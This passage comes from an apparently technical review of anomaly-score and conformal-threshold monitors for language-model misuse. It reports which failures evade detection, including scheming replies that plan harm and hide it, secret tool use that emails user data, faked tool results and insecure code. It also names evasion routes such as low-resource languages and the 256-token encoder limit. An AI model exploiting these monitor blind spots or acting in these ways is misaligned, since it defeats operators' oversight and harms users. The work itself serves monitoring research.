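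The restricted set has 85,164 conversations. The prompts come from hh-rlhf, a language model wrote the replies with varying degrees of harmful intent, and another model graded the results as safe or unsafe. To check for leaks, the researchers had a language model judge search samples of the training data for the seven failures. The judge usually reported matches in under 1% of conversations, but in 7.8% for one type. The researchers attribute most of these matches to the judge's mistakes.

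Feng and colleagues combined the guard model's output with two anomaly scores. One is the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's last-token hidden state from those of the safe training conversations. The other is perplexity, computed by a separate model fine-tuned on the same safe conversations, so it measures how unusual a text is compared with those conversations rather than with text in general.

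The scores have very different scales. Mahalanobis distances typically ranged from 50 to 100, while the guard model's raw outputs were much smaller. The combined score is a weighted sum:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_anomaly(x).

To choose λ, the researchers used additional safe and unsafe conversations of the same kind as the training data, not the seven held-out failures. For each λ, they set the threshold so that 1% of the safe conversations exceeded it, then measured recall on the unsafe ones. They kept the largest λ that did not reduce this recall, which gave the anomaly score as much influence as possible without missing more of the known harms.

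Suppose λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 2. A conversation with a guard output of −5 and a distance of 90 scores −5 + 0.1 × 90 = 4, so the monitor flags it even though the guard model classifies it as safe. With a guard output of −8, the score would be 1 and the conversation would pass, so a strongly negative guard output can still offset a large distance.

### Which failures the anomaly score caught

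Feng and colleagues report the most complete results for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model. The table gives recall when 1% of familiar safe conversations are falsely flagged.

| Failure | What happens | Guard model | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | A disguised request gets a harmful answer | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | The assistant's visible reasoning plans harm and how to hide it | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
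| Extreme sycophancy | The assistant flatters the user instead of being truthful | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | The assistant subtly pushes the user towards harmful behaviour | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Missing tools | The assistant pretends that a failed or nonexistent tool worked | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | The assistant secretly uses a tool, for example to email user data | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
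| Insecure code | The assistant writes code with security holes | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |

Scheming, sycophancy and controlling occur in the assistant's replies to ordinary prompts, so a monitor that reads only prompts could not detect them.

The published average recall rises from 38.8% for the guard model alone to 44.8% with Mahalanobis added, and to 45.7% with both Mahalanobis and perplexity. These averages include an eighth test, on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, where recall was about 91% in every case. Excluding that test lowers the averages to 31.3%, 38.1% and 39.2% for the seven held-out failures, but makes the gain over the guard model slightly larger.

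Jailbreaks showed the largest gain, at 24 points with both scores. Insecure code and tool deception remained almost undetected. The best recall on insecure code was 1.8%, compared with 1% for flagging conversations at random. Perplexity failed partly because a deceptive tool call contains only a few unusual tokens, and averaging over the conversation dilutes them. Adding perplexity to Mahalanobis lowered recall on all three of these failures.

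The Mahalanobis result is more surprising, because code and tool calls look very different from the chat conversations in the reference set. Feng and colleagues suggest that the guard model's hidden states lose distinctions that its training did not require. They do not report the Mahalanobis score by itself, so the guard model's rating of these conversations as very safe may also have outweighed it.

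The gain depended heavily on the vector. Feng and colleagues also tried averaging the guard model's hidden states over all tokens, taking the largest value of each coordinate across the tokens, and using the original Gemma model's hidden states instead. These alternatives gave published averages of 39.3% to 40.6%, barely above the guard model's 38.8%. The researchers compared the vectors on the held-out failures themselves, which may overstate the best one's advantage. But the chosen vector raised the average on all six Gemma and Qwen models they tested, by 2.6 to 7.6 points.

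An operator could get a similar improvement by accepting more false alarms. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the guard model alone averaged 44.1%, close to the 44.8% it reached with Mahalanobis at 1%. At 0.5%, adding Mahalanobis reportedly raised the average by 1.2 points. That figure is less certain because the same table gives 43.1% for the guard model with Mahalanobis at 1%, while the main result is 44.8%.

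### Larger guard models and broader training data

Feng and colleagues also compared adding anomaly scores with using a larger guard model. A Qwen2.5 guard model with 1.5 billion parameters, combined with both anomaly scores, averaged 36.7%, while a guard model with 32 billion parameters averaged 36.0% by itself. The smaller system runs a second 1.5-billion-parameter model to calculate perplexity, but it still uses much less compute.

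The small Qwen combination caught more scheming conversations than the large Qwen guard model (43% compared with 25%) but fewer controlling ones (74% compared with 86%). The small combination's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where the 2-billion-parameter version with both anomaly scores averaged 34.8%, compared with 40.4% for the 27-billion-parameter guard model alone.

Another option is to train the guard model on more kinds of harm. For each of the seven failures, the researchers trained a Gemma 2 9B guard model on the original data plus examples of the other six. Average recall on the failure left out was 51.8%, compared with 39.2% from adding both anomaly scores. Recall rose to 81.6% on scheming and 40.7% on hidden tool use, but stayed at 1.9% on insecure code. The anomaly scores did better on jailbreaks, catching 70.0% of them, while the retrained models caught 61.2%.

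Some of this improvement comes from similarities between the failures, since two of them involve tools. The guard model may also have learned to recognise tool use rather than harm. The tool conversations added to the training data were all unsafe, and the false-alarm test apparently contained no harmless tool use, so a model that flagged every tool call would have scored well.

Feng and colleagues conclude that varied training data helps with only some failures. They compared each broadly trained model with six narrower ones, counting a failure as detected if any of the six flagged it. But each narrow model was allowed a 1% false-alarm rate, so together the six could flag up to 6% of safe conversations. The comparison therefore understates the benefit of broad training. Feng and colleagues did not test a broadly trained guard model with an anomaly score added.

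### Harmless conversations in Swahili

Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili to measure how often safe but unfamiliar inputs would be flagged. They kept the thresholds that flagged 1% of the familiar safe conversations.

| Monitor (Gemma 2 9B) | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard model | 0.0% |
| Guard model and perplexity | 10.9% |
| Guard model and Mahalanobis | 98.4% |
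| Guard model, perplexity and Mahalanobis | 97.8% |
| Guard model and Mahalanobis, with 20 Swahili examples added | 7.6% |

The Mahalanobis combination flagged nearly every harmless conversation in Swahili and almost no insecure code. If 1% of an operator's normal conversations were in a language missing from the reference set, and the monitor flagged them as often as it flagged Swahili, the overall false-alarm rate would rise from 1% to about 2%.

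Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis score cut the false-alarm rate to 7.6%. Average recall on the benchmark stayed at 44.8%. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can easily remove false alarms once they verify that the inputs are harmless.

The covariance matrix helps explain why so few examples can have such a large effect. Suppose Swahili shifts every hidden state by roughly the same amount δ, in a direction where English conversations barely vary. If m of the n reference conversations are in Swahili, they add about (m/n)δ² to the variance in that direction. The shift can then contribute at most about

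δ² / ((m/n)δ²) = n/m

to the squared Mahalanobis distance, however large δ is. With 20 Swahili examples among 40,000 conversations, the limit is 2,000. Gemma 2 9B has hidden states of 3,584 numbers, so a normal squared distance is about 3,584. The distance itself would rise from about 60 to at most 75, which is within the typical range of 50 to 100. Without the Swahili examples, the shift could raise the distance far beyond that range.

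This repair works best when the unfamiliar inputs all differ from the reference set in the same way, as machine translations into one language probably do. For a mixture of new languages, file formats and subjects, the repair would need examples of each. Even after the repair, the monitor flagged harmless Swahili conversations at nearly eight times the intended rate.

The test contained no harmful conversations in Swahili. The guard model flagged none of the harmless ones, but that might also happen if it could not understand Swahili. If it could not, the Mahalanobis score was the only part of the monitor likely to flag a harmful Swahili conversation, and the added examples would have made it less likely to do so.

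## Conformal p-values and the false-alarm rate

Nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores have no built-in threshold. A Gaussian formula can provide one, but real scores may not fit its assumptions, as in the LatentBiopsy test. Conformal methods avoid this problem by ranking each new score among the scores of normal prompts held back for calibration.

Suppose the tax service has n calibration questions. The conformal p-value of a new prompt with score s is

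p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as s) / (n + 1).

A small p-value means that few normal questions score as high as the new prompt. If four of 999 calibration questions score 0.46 or more, the bitcoin question has a p-value of 5/1,000, or 0.5%. The operator chooses a tolerated false-alarm rate α, and the monitor flags every prompt with p ≤ α. With n = 999 and α = 1%, the monitor flags a prompt when at most nine calibration scores equal or exceed its own, because (1 + 9)/1,000 is 1%. The threshold is therefore the tenth-highest calibration score.

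A p-value of 0.5% means that at most one normal prompt in 200 should get a p-value this low, not that the prompt has a 99.5% chance of being harmful. When harmful prompts are much rarer than one in 200, most prompts with a p-value this low are still normal.

### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee depends on exchangeability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define a sequence as exchangeable if reordering it never changes its joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so is a random sample without replacement from a fixed collection. If the tax service shuffles last month's log and sets aside 999 questions, those questions are exchangeable with the rest of the log. They are exchangeable with next month's questions only if customers keep asking the same kinds of questions.

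Suppose the new prompt is normal and no two scores are equal. Rank its score together with the 999 calibration scores, from highest to lowest. Under exchangeability every ordering is equally likely, so the new score has the same chance of landing in each of the 1,000 positions. Its p-value is its position divided by 1,000. The p-value is therefore 1% or less when the prompt ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/1,000. In general,

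P(p ≤ α) = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. Ties can only make false alarms rarer, because the formula puts the new prompt last among all prompts with the same score.

The proof uses only the score's rank, so it holds for a nearest-neighbour distance, a Mahalanobis distance or even a number unrelated to the prompt. But the operator has to fit the score without the calibration questions, because including them would make their scores too low.

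The scoring rule must also stay the same for calibration prompts and new ones. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe nonconform, an open-source package that computes conformal p-values for existing anomaly detectors. They warn that several detectors in PyOD, a widely used library, are unsuitable because they do not use a fixed scoring function after training. T3 has a similar problem, since two of its four statistics depend on the other prompts in the batch. A normal prompt may get a different score among attacks than among other normal prompts, so its score may not be comparable with the calibration scores.

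### The smallest possible p-value

The smallest possible p-value with n calibration prompts is 1/(n + 1), which a prompt gets when it outscores all of them. For 50 calibration prompts this is 1/51, or about 2%, so a monitor with α = 1% can never flag anything. It needs at least 99 calibration prompts.

By the ranking argument, a new normal prompt has a 1 in 51 chance of outscoring all 50 calibration prompts. If an operator dropped the added ones from the formula and flagged every prompt that did so, the false-alarm rate would appear to be zero, because no calibration prompt exceeds that threshold.

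Stricter false-alarm rates require more calibration prompts, at least 1,999 for a rate of 0.05% and at least 19,999 for 0.005%. The larger number is about four times as many questions as the tax service has stored.

The nonconform package offers two ways to get smaller p-values from limited data. The first refits the detector several times on different parts of the data, so that every prompt can contribute to both fitting and calibration, but its guarantee is weaker than when separate data are used for each. The second replaces the ranks with a smooth curve fitted to the calibration scores, which allows arbitrarily small p-values. Hennhöfer and colleagues caution that the second has no finite-sample guarantee. It relies on the fitted curve in the tail, where calibration data are scarcest.

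### The rate for one calibration set

The 1% rate is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. The tax service draws one set and may use it for months. If the scores in that set happen to be low, the threshold will be too low for as long as the service uses it.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe how much the false-alarm rate can vary between calibration sets. If the prompts are independent draws and the scores are continuous, the rate for a fixed calibration set follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋. This is because, for each calibration prompt, the share of all normal prompts that score higher is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With n = 999 and ℓ = 10, the threshold is the tenth-highest calibration score, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal prompts that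 score above it. That share is the tenth-smallest of 999 independent uniform random numbers, so it follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution.

| Calibration prompts | Range containing the true rate for 95% of calibration sets, at α = 1% |
|---|---|
| 99 | 0.03% to 3.7% |
| 999 | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 9,999 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

The true false-alarm rate varies between calibration sets. Its standard deviation is √(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)) when α(n + 1) is a whole number, where α is the target rate and n is the number of calibration prompts. Ten times as much calibration data therefore reduces the standard deviation about threefold. With a 1% target and 999 prompts, about 46% of calibration sets produce a true rate above 1%.

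An operator who wants more certainty that the false-alarm rate is below 1% can use a stricter rule, though this lowers recall. If the monitor flags a prompt only when at most five of the 999 calibration scores equal or exceed the prompt's score, the average false-alarm rate falls to 0.6%, and the chance that the true rate exceeds 1% falls from 46% to about 7%.

Bates and colleagues extend this idea to every threshold at once, so an operator can choose α after seeing the scores. Their adjusted p-values are valid at all thresholds for at least 90% of calibration sets, or another share chosen in advance. With 1,000 calibration prompts, one version of the adjustment raises a p-value of 2.5% to about 3.8% and the smallest possible p-value from 0.1% to about 0.46%.

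These results require independent draws, a stronger condition than exchangeability. A calibration set of 999 questions from 50 customers probably contains less information than one from 999 customers, because each customer's questions tend to resemble one another. The true rate could then vary more than the table shows.

### Uneven false alarms across groups

The guarantee is also an average over users. Suppose 95% of the tax service's questions are in English and 5% are in Portuguese. If the monitor flags 0.5% of normal English questions and 10.5% of normal Portuguese ones, the overall rate is

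0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10.5% = 1%.

The guarantee holds, but Portuguese speakers are 21 times as likely to trigger a false alarm and account for more than half of all false alarms.

A more extreme case could arise with Feng and colleagues' monitor, which flagged nearly all harmless Swahili conversations. If Swahili made up 1% of both the calibration set and the traffic, a conformal threshold would keep the average false-alarm rate at 1%, but most of the false alarms would fall on Swahili speakers. The threshold would also rise to roughly the level of Swahili scores, so the monitor would flag an attack in English only if it looked about as unusual as Swahili.

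The remedy is to calibrate each group separately:

p = (1 + number of the group's calibration scores at least as large as s) / (1 + size of the group's calibration set).

The ranking argument applies within each group, so no group has an average false-alarm rate above α. Angelopoulos and colleagues present this as a case of Mondrian conformal prediction, in which the designer divides the data into groups in advance. The monitor has to identify each new prompt's group, for example by detecting its language.

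Each group needs about 1/α calibration examples of its own. About 50 of the tax service's 999 calibration questions would be in Portuguese, so the monitor could never flag a Portuguese prompt at 1%. An attacker could avoid detection by writing in Portuguese. The service would have to collect at least 49 more Portuguese questions or accept a false-alarm rate of 2% for that group.

Narrower groups would give a more precise guarantee, but Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no method can give a useful guarantee at every exact value of a continuous feature without further assumptions. A finite calibration set almost never contains the exact value in question, so unusual behaviour there could go undetected. Any method that gives a guarantee at every value for all distributions is no more informative than one that ignores the data.

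Localised p-values are a compromise. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values*, count each calibration example according to how similar it is to the new one. Their formula is

p = (Σ wᵢ [Sᵢ ≥ s] + u w₀) / (Σ wᵢ + w₀),

where the bracket is 1 if calibration score Sᵢ is at least s and 0 otherwise. To set the weights, the method draws a random point near the new input. Each wᵢ depends on how close calibration input i is to that point, w₀ is the new input's own weight, and u is a random number between 0 and 1. With equal weights and u = 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

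Wu and colleagues prove that the average false-alarm rate stays at or below α. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the rate is also approximately correct within any fixed group, even if the operator hasn't named the groups. But a small neighbourhood contains few calibration prompts, and in ten dimensions, halving its width divides its volume by about 1,000. The method therefore seems better suited to a few features, such as prompt length and time of day, than to a hidden state with 2,560 numbers. Because the method uses random draws, the same prompt can also get a different p-value each time.

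### No guarantee about recall

A monitor that gave each prompt a random score would have valid conformal p-values. At α = 1%, it would flag 1% of normal prompts and 1% of harmful ones. A score that ranks harmful prompts as more typical than safe ones, as the Mahalanobis score did on MaliciousInstruct, would also have a 1% false-alarm rate, but it could catch fewer than 1% of harmful prompts.

Calibration changes only where the operator sets the threshold for flagging prompts. It can't improve a weak score, because the p-value never rises as the score rises. Converting scores to p-values therefore leaves the ranking of prompts unchanged, apart from creating some ties, and the AUROC stays almost the same.

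### Controlling the share of false flags

When harmful prompts are rare, most flags can be false even at a low false-alarm rate. An operator who reviews prompts in batches can instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false.

The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For a batch of m prompts and a target rate q, it works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
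2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m.
3. Flag the k prompts with the smallest p-values.

Suppose a batch of five prompts has p-values of 0.1%, 0.4%, 2%, 30% and 60%, and q is 10%. The limits for the five positions are 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. The third p-value is within its limit and the last two are not, so the procedure flags the first three prompts.

Testing m prompts at a p-value threshold t should produce at most about mt false flags. If k prompts fall below the threshold, the share of false flags among them is at most about mt/k. The procedure uses the largest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below q.

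The standard proof assumes that the p-values are independent, but conformal p-values share a calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new prompt gets a smaller p-value. Bates and colleagues show that with continuous scores and n calibration prompts, the correlation between the p-values of two normal prompts is exactly 1/(n + 2), or about 0.001 when n is 999.

Even such a small correlation can matter when many p-values are combined. Fisher's combination test, for example, sums the logarithms of the p-values to check whether a batch contains any anomalies. Bates and colleagues calculated that, for large batches three times the size of the calibration set, a test designed to raise a false alarm on 5% of normal batches raises one on 20.5%. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the false-alarm rate is above about 72%.

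The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is not affected in this way, because it remains valid under the kind of dependence that a shared calibration set creates, which tends to push all the normal p-values in the same direction. Bates and colleagues prove that the false discovery rate, again averaged over calibration sets, stays at or below q. Their adjusted p-values provide a stronger guarantee for a particular calibration set.

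They tested both versions on seven standard anomaly-detection datasets, none of them text. Each test batch contained 10% anomalies, the target false discovery rate was 20%, and the procedure included a correction for the estimated share of normal items. The table shows results for four of the datasets. The "unlucky" columns give the false discovery rate that one in ten random splits of the data exceeded.

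| Collection | Unlucky rate, ordinary p-values | Unlucky rate, adjusted | Average recall, ordinary | Average recall, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space-shuttle readings | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| Credit-card fraud | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |

The adjustment barely reduced recall where the detector separated the anomalies well, but removed most of it where the separation was poor. Distance scores often separate harmful prompts poorly, so a prompt monitor could lose most of its recall, as in the last two rows.

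The procedure also needs a large calibration set when harmful prompts are rare. With a batch of 1,000 prompts, a target of 10% and 999 calibration prompts, the smallest possible p-value is 0.1%, but the limit for a single flag is 10%/1,000, or 0.01%. The procedure therefore can't flag a lone attack, however unusual it is. It can flag prompts at the minimum p-value only if at least ten of them outscore the entire calibration set. Catching a lone attack would take at least 9,999 calibration prompts. In a batch of one million prompts containing 100 attacks, the procedure would need about 90,000 calibration prompts, even if every attack outscored all of them.

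Ranking a batch also requires waiting for it to fill, so the procedure suits a nightly review better than a monitor that has to decide before the model answers. Sequential versions exist, but Hennhöfer and colleagues note that they are more conservative because they cannot use later p-values. The nonconform package applies the batch procedure automatically. In a demonstration on the shuttle readings with 1,000 calibration examples, 18% of its flags were false, against a target of 20%, and its recall was 99%.

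### A test on specialised medical models

*Polysemantic Dropout* (Gupta, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) applied conformal p-values to two medical language models, EYE-LLaMA for eye care and MentaLLaMA for mental health. The aim was to detect questions outside each model's speciality rather than harmful ones.

Gupta and colleagues base their anomaly score on how easily the model's answer changes, because they expected unfamiliar questions to produce more fragile answers. The detector switches off the most active neurons in one layer, five more at a time, up to 30. After each step the model answers again, and GPT-4o-mini judges whether the meaning has changed. The fewer neurons it takes to change the answer, the higher the score.

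One study computed a p-value at each of three layers and combined them by doubling their average, which preserves the false-alarm guarantee however the p-values depend on one another. The anomalies were questions about COVID-19 research and questions from Indian medical entrance exams.

| AUROC | EYE-LLaMA, COVID-19 | EYE-LLaMA, exams | MentaLLaMA, COVID-19 | MentaLLaMA, exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
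| Raw score, layer 7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| p-value, layer 7 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Combined p-value, three layers | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The difference between the first two rows is puzzling, because a p-value preserves the ranking of the scores it comes from, and converting the layer-7 scores should therefore barely change the AUROC. The two methods must differ in some other way, perhaps in how they handle questions whose answer never changed, for which the score is undefined. The result is therefore not evidence that conformal calibration improves detection.

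Gupta and colleagues checked the false-alarm rate at thresholds from 0 to 50% in steps of 5 points. The rate stayed within the limit for EYE-LLaMA but exceeded it for MentaLLaMA at some of the higher thresholds. They suggest the calibration data represented the training distribution poorly, but they split the familiar questions into calibration and test sets at random, which should make them exchangeable. The treatment of undefined scores may be a better explanation, because the method leaves out any layer where the answer did not change.

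The experiment does not show whether the detector works at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The score can take only about six values at each layer, so many questions tie. If 20% of calibration questions share the highest score, no p-value from that layer can fall below 20%. The method also takes a lot of computation, since checking one question can require more than a dozen extra answers.

### Conformal and ordinary thresholds compared

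Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) compared conformal thresholds with ordinary ones on email in *ConformalGuard*. They took their scores from three classifiers rather than from distances. One was a fine-tuned BERT model. The other two were older general models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which they asked for the probability that an email was phishing. About 71% of the malicious emails were in fact spam.

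The ordinary threshold came from a validation set with 1,705 legitimate emails, and the conformal threshold from a separate set of 2,000 legitimate emails. Both were set for a 1% false-alarm rate on a test set of 3,911 legitimate and 4,080 malicious emails.

| Scorer | False alarms, ordinary | False alarms, conformal | Recall, ordinary | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
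| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

The conformal threshold met the target for all three scorers, while the ordinary one met it only for BERT. Claude gave only 11 different scores and GPT-4o only 10, so large groups of emails had the same score and no threshold could separate them. Bista and colleagues also tried temperature scaling and isotonic regression, two common ways of correcting a classifier's probabilities. Neither changed any decision for Claude or GPT-4o, because these methods don't separate emails that have the same score.

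The handling of ties is a more likely reason than sampling error for Claude's ordinary threshold missing its target so badly. With 1,705 legitimate emails, the estimated rate should usually be within about half a percentage point of the true one, which is too little to explain the miss. If the cutoff falls on a tied score and the rule flags every email with that score, the rate can jump well past the target. The conformal formula flags the tied emails only if all of them fit within the limit. An ordinary threshold could follow the same rule, and Bista and colleagues acknowledge that a raw threshold chosen with knowledge of the test labels could match the conformal one exactly.

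The BERT results are a better guide to distance scores, which rarely tie, and the two thresholds performed almost equally well on BERT. Bista and colleagues calculate that if 2% of emails were malicious, the conformal threshold would reduce false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails. The reduction comes from a slightly stricter threshold, and an operator could also get it by setting an ordinary threshold for a lower false-alarm rate. The main benefit of the conformal method is therefore a known margin of error when the calibration set is large and the scores are continuous. If the set is small or many scores tie, the method also prevents mistakes in setting the threshold.

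More detailed scores reduced the loss of recall. Averaging three GPT-4o scores for each email, generated with some randomness, raised the number of different scores to 105. Recall at the conformal threshold was then 73.2%, with 0.5% false alarms. Breaking ties at random raised recall to 80.0%, but 17.2% of decisions then depended on a random number, so an analyst who ran the same email twice might get two different answers.

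Bista and colleagues also use p-values to choose between responses. An email with a p-value above 10% passes, and one between 1% and 10% goes to an analyst. A specialist reviews emails between 0.5% and 1%, and the system reversibly blocks those at 0.5% or less. Under exchangeability, at most 1% of legitimate emails should be sent to the specialist or blocked. The tax service could use the same design to send moderately unusual questions to a guard model and only the most extreme ones to a person.

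They recommend at least 1,000 legitimate calibration examples. With random sets of 100 examples, BERT's average false-alarm rate was 0.6%, but its standard deviation was also 0.6 points, so the rate for an individual set could easily exceed 1%. With sets of 1,000, the standard deviation was 0.2 points.

The guarantee failed in some tests where the legitimate emails came from a different source than the calibration emails. BERT calibrated on emails from the energy company Enron had a false-alarm rate of 2.1% on legitimate emails from the SpamAssassin collection, about twice the target. GPT-4o had a rate of 1.7% when calibrated on SpamAssassin and tested on Enron, while Claude stayed below 1% in both directions.

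## Choosing the reference set

A reference-set monitor treats a prompt as normal if it is similar to the stored prompts, so choosing the reference set also determines what the monitor will accept. A few stored questions about cryptocurrency would have let the bitcoin question through, and a few about hiding rental income would let similar questions through as well.

With the nearest-neighbour score, adding a prompt to the reference set can shorten an input's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour but can't lengthen it. At a fixed threshold, the detector therefore flags the same inputs as before or fewer, and the ones it stops flagging may be harmless or harmful. An addition is worthwhile if it covers normal traffic that the set was missing without covering many attacks.

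### Public instructions or the service's own traffic

A reference set can be built from public data before a service has any users. Ganguly and colleagues used three collections of general instructions (Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant), and one version of their monitor had a high AUROC on most benchmarks with only 500 reference prompts. But most of the safe test prompts came from the same collections, so the results don't show how often the monitor would flag prompts from a particular service's customers.

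Public instructions would be a poor reference set for the tax service. They include requests for recipes and poems, which tax customers don't send but an attacker might use as a disguise, and they probably include very few questions about deductions.

The service's own past traffic should fit better, but evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested detectors that screen the emails, files and other material an AI agent reads for planted instructions. They trained the detectors on two simulated applications, such as banking and Slack, and tested them on two others. They set each threshold to flag 1% of normal material, taken either from the training applications or from the application being tested. The table gives the share of successful attacks (those that fooled the agent) that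 each detector caught in the new applications.

| Detector | Threshold from training applications | Threshold from the new application |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 38% | 87% |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 82% | 74% |

Both detectors are trained classifiers, but an operator would set the threshold for a distance score in the same way. Using the service's own traffic keeps the false-alarm rate close to its target, but the probe's results show that it doesn't always raise recall.

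Kale and Vishwanath also compared different kinds of normal examples. Their original training data let a probe succeed by detecting the point in a conversation where attacks usually arrived. They then added clean twins, the same moments in the same tasks without the planted text. In applications included in the probe's training data, this cut false alarms at such moments from 57% to 22%. Adding the same number of clean examples from other points in the conversations cut them only to 45%. Normal examples are therefore most useful when they share the length, format and setting of likely attacks, because the remaining difference is then more likely to be the attack.

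### kNNGuard on long prompts

Ronchetti provides the most detailed test of a mismatched reference set. kNNGuard compares a prompt's hidden states and embedding with those of 50 allowed and 50 rejected examples. Ronchetti used examples no longer than 256 tokens, then tested kNNGuard on prompts of up to 6,459 tokens.

One task was content moderation, with prompts involving hate speech, violence, self-harm and similar subjects. In the other, the filter had to reject answers that the accompanying passage did not support. The table gives AUROCs averaged over Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it.

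| Task | Score | Up to 256 tokens | 257–1,000 tokens | Over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | Hidden states | 0.742 | 0.682 | 0.554 |
| Content moderation | Combined with embeddings | 0.778 | 0.773 | 0.721 |
| Answer checking | Hidden states | 0.994 | 0.710 | 0.556 |
| Answer checking | Combined with embeddings | 0.994 | 0.708 | 0.557 |

On long prompts, the hidden-state score was only slightly better than guessing on both tasks. In content moderation, this failure was partly hidden in the combined score because the embeddings still worked.

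Ronchetti gives three causes. The first is that long prompts have different hidden states from short ones. In the answer-checking task on Qwen3.5-4B, the average cosine distance from a prompt to its 13 nearest bank entries rose from 0.706 for short prompts to 0.869 for long ones, where 1 means that two vectors are at right angles. If length moves all long prompts in the same direction, their nearest neighbours will tend to be the same few bank entries whether or not the prompts are acceptable, so the vote will do little to distinguish acceptable prompts from unacceptable ones.

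Length is probably not the whole explanation, since the short bank came from a single collection. On the same model, the average vector of acceptable medium-length prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.179 to the bank's average, compared with 0.255 for long prompts. If length alone caused the shift, the long prompts should be the least similar. Ronchetti cites Kale and Vishwanath for the effect of length, but their main evidence is that seven statistics about a conversation's position and length could identify attacks in a standard test, with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. This shows that length can predict the label in a benchmark, but it doesn't show that length changes hidden states.

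The second cause is that the standard encoder reads only 256 tokens. In the answer-checking task, the passage came first, so the question and answer fell outside the limit in about 61% to 66% of medium prompts and in every long one. The limit mattered much less for content moderation, where the harmful subject usually ran through the whole prompt. On Qwen3.5-4B, embeddings of the first, middle and last 256 tokens had AUROCs of 0.827, 0.834 and 0.808.

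The third cause is that a single vector has to represent thousands of tokens. One harmful statement or factual error may barely affect it.

### Repairs for long prompts

Ronchetti tested several repairs that require no training. The results for content moderation prompts of more than 1,000 tokens were:

| Reference bank and method | Hidden states | Embeddings | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short bank | 0.554 | 0.785 | 0.721 |
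| One bank, half short and half long | 0.672 | 0.895 | 0.876 |
| Separate banks for short and long prompts | 0.722 | 0.894 | 0.886 |
| Separate banks and a longer-context encoder | 0.722 | 0.847 | 0.828 |
| Separate banks, longer-context encoder and windows | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.853 |

With separate banks, the filter counts a prompt's tokens and, if there are more than 256, compares the prompt with a bank of prompts longer than 512 tokens. This adds no delay. Each bank has its own means, standard deviations and layer weights, whereas a mixed bank uses one set of values for two very different groups. The mixed bank lowered the combined AUROC for short prompts by 0.019 on Qwen3.5-4B and by 0.046 on Gemma-4-E4B-it. For long prompts, the combined scores for mixed and separate banks were too close to show which is better.

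The longer-context encoder reads up to 32,768 tokens, but it lowered the AUROC on long prompts. Ronchetti attributes the drop to comparing whole texts of very different lengths, whereas the original encoder cuts both the stored and the new prompts to the same length.

Scoring in windows means reading the hidden state at every 256th token, scoring each one against the bank and averaging the two highest scores. The model computes these hidden states anyway, so the method needs no second pass. It produced the best hidden-state result, 0.828. It also makes the threshold harder to set, because a prompt of 6,400 tokens has 25 windows in which to get a high score by chance, while one of 1,280 tokens has five. An operator would need to check the false-alarm rate separately for different lengths.

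With a better bank, the AUROC of the original encoder used alone rose from 0.785 to 0.894, higher than any hidden-state or combined version. The encoder never read more than 256 tokens of any prompt, so some of this gain probably came from storing the kinds of text that long prompts contain, rather than from their length. An attacker could still exploit the 256-token limit.

None of the repairs worked well for checking answers against long passages. The best hidden-state AUROC was 0.607, with separate banks. Using windows lowered it to 0.562, because the answer comes at the end and the hidden states before it can't reflect it. Embeddings stayed near chance even with the question and answer attached to every piece of the passage. A supported answer and a contradicted one can use almost the same words, and Ronchetti recommends against using embeddings for this task.

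For medium-length passages, the mixed bank raised the hidden-state AUROC from 0.710 to 0.853, while separate banks lowered it to 0.649. Ronchetti points out that prompts of 257 to 512 tokens fall between the two separate banks. The sources may also matter, because the short and long banks came from different collections and only the mixed bank contained examples from both. An operator who divides a reference set by length should therefore check that each part covers the full range of lengths and subjects of the inputs that will be compared with it.

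### How large the set should be

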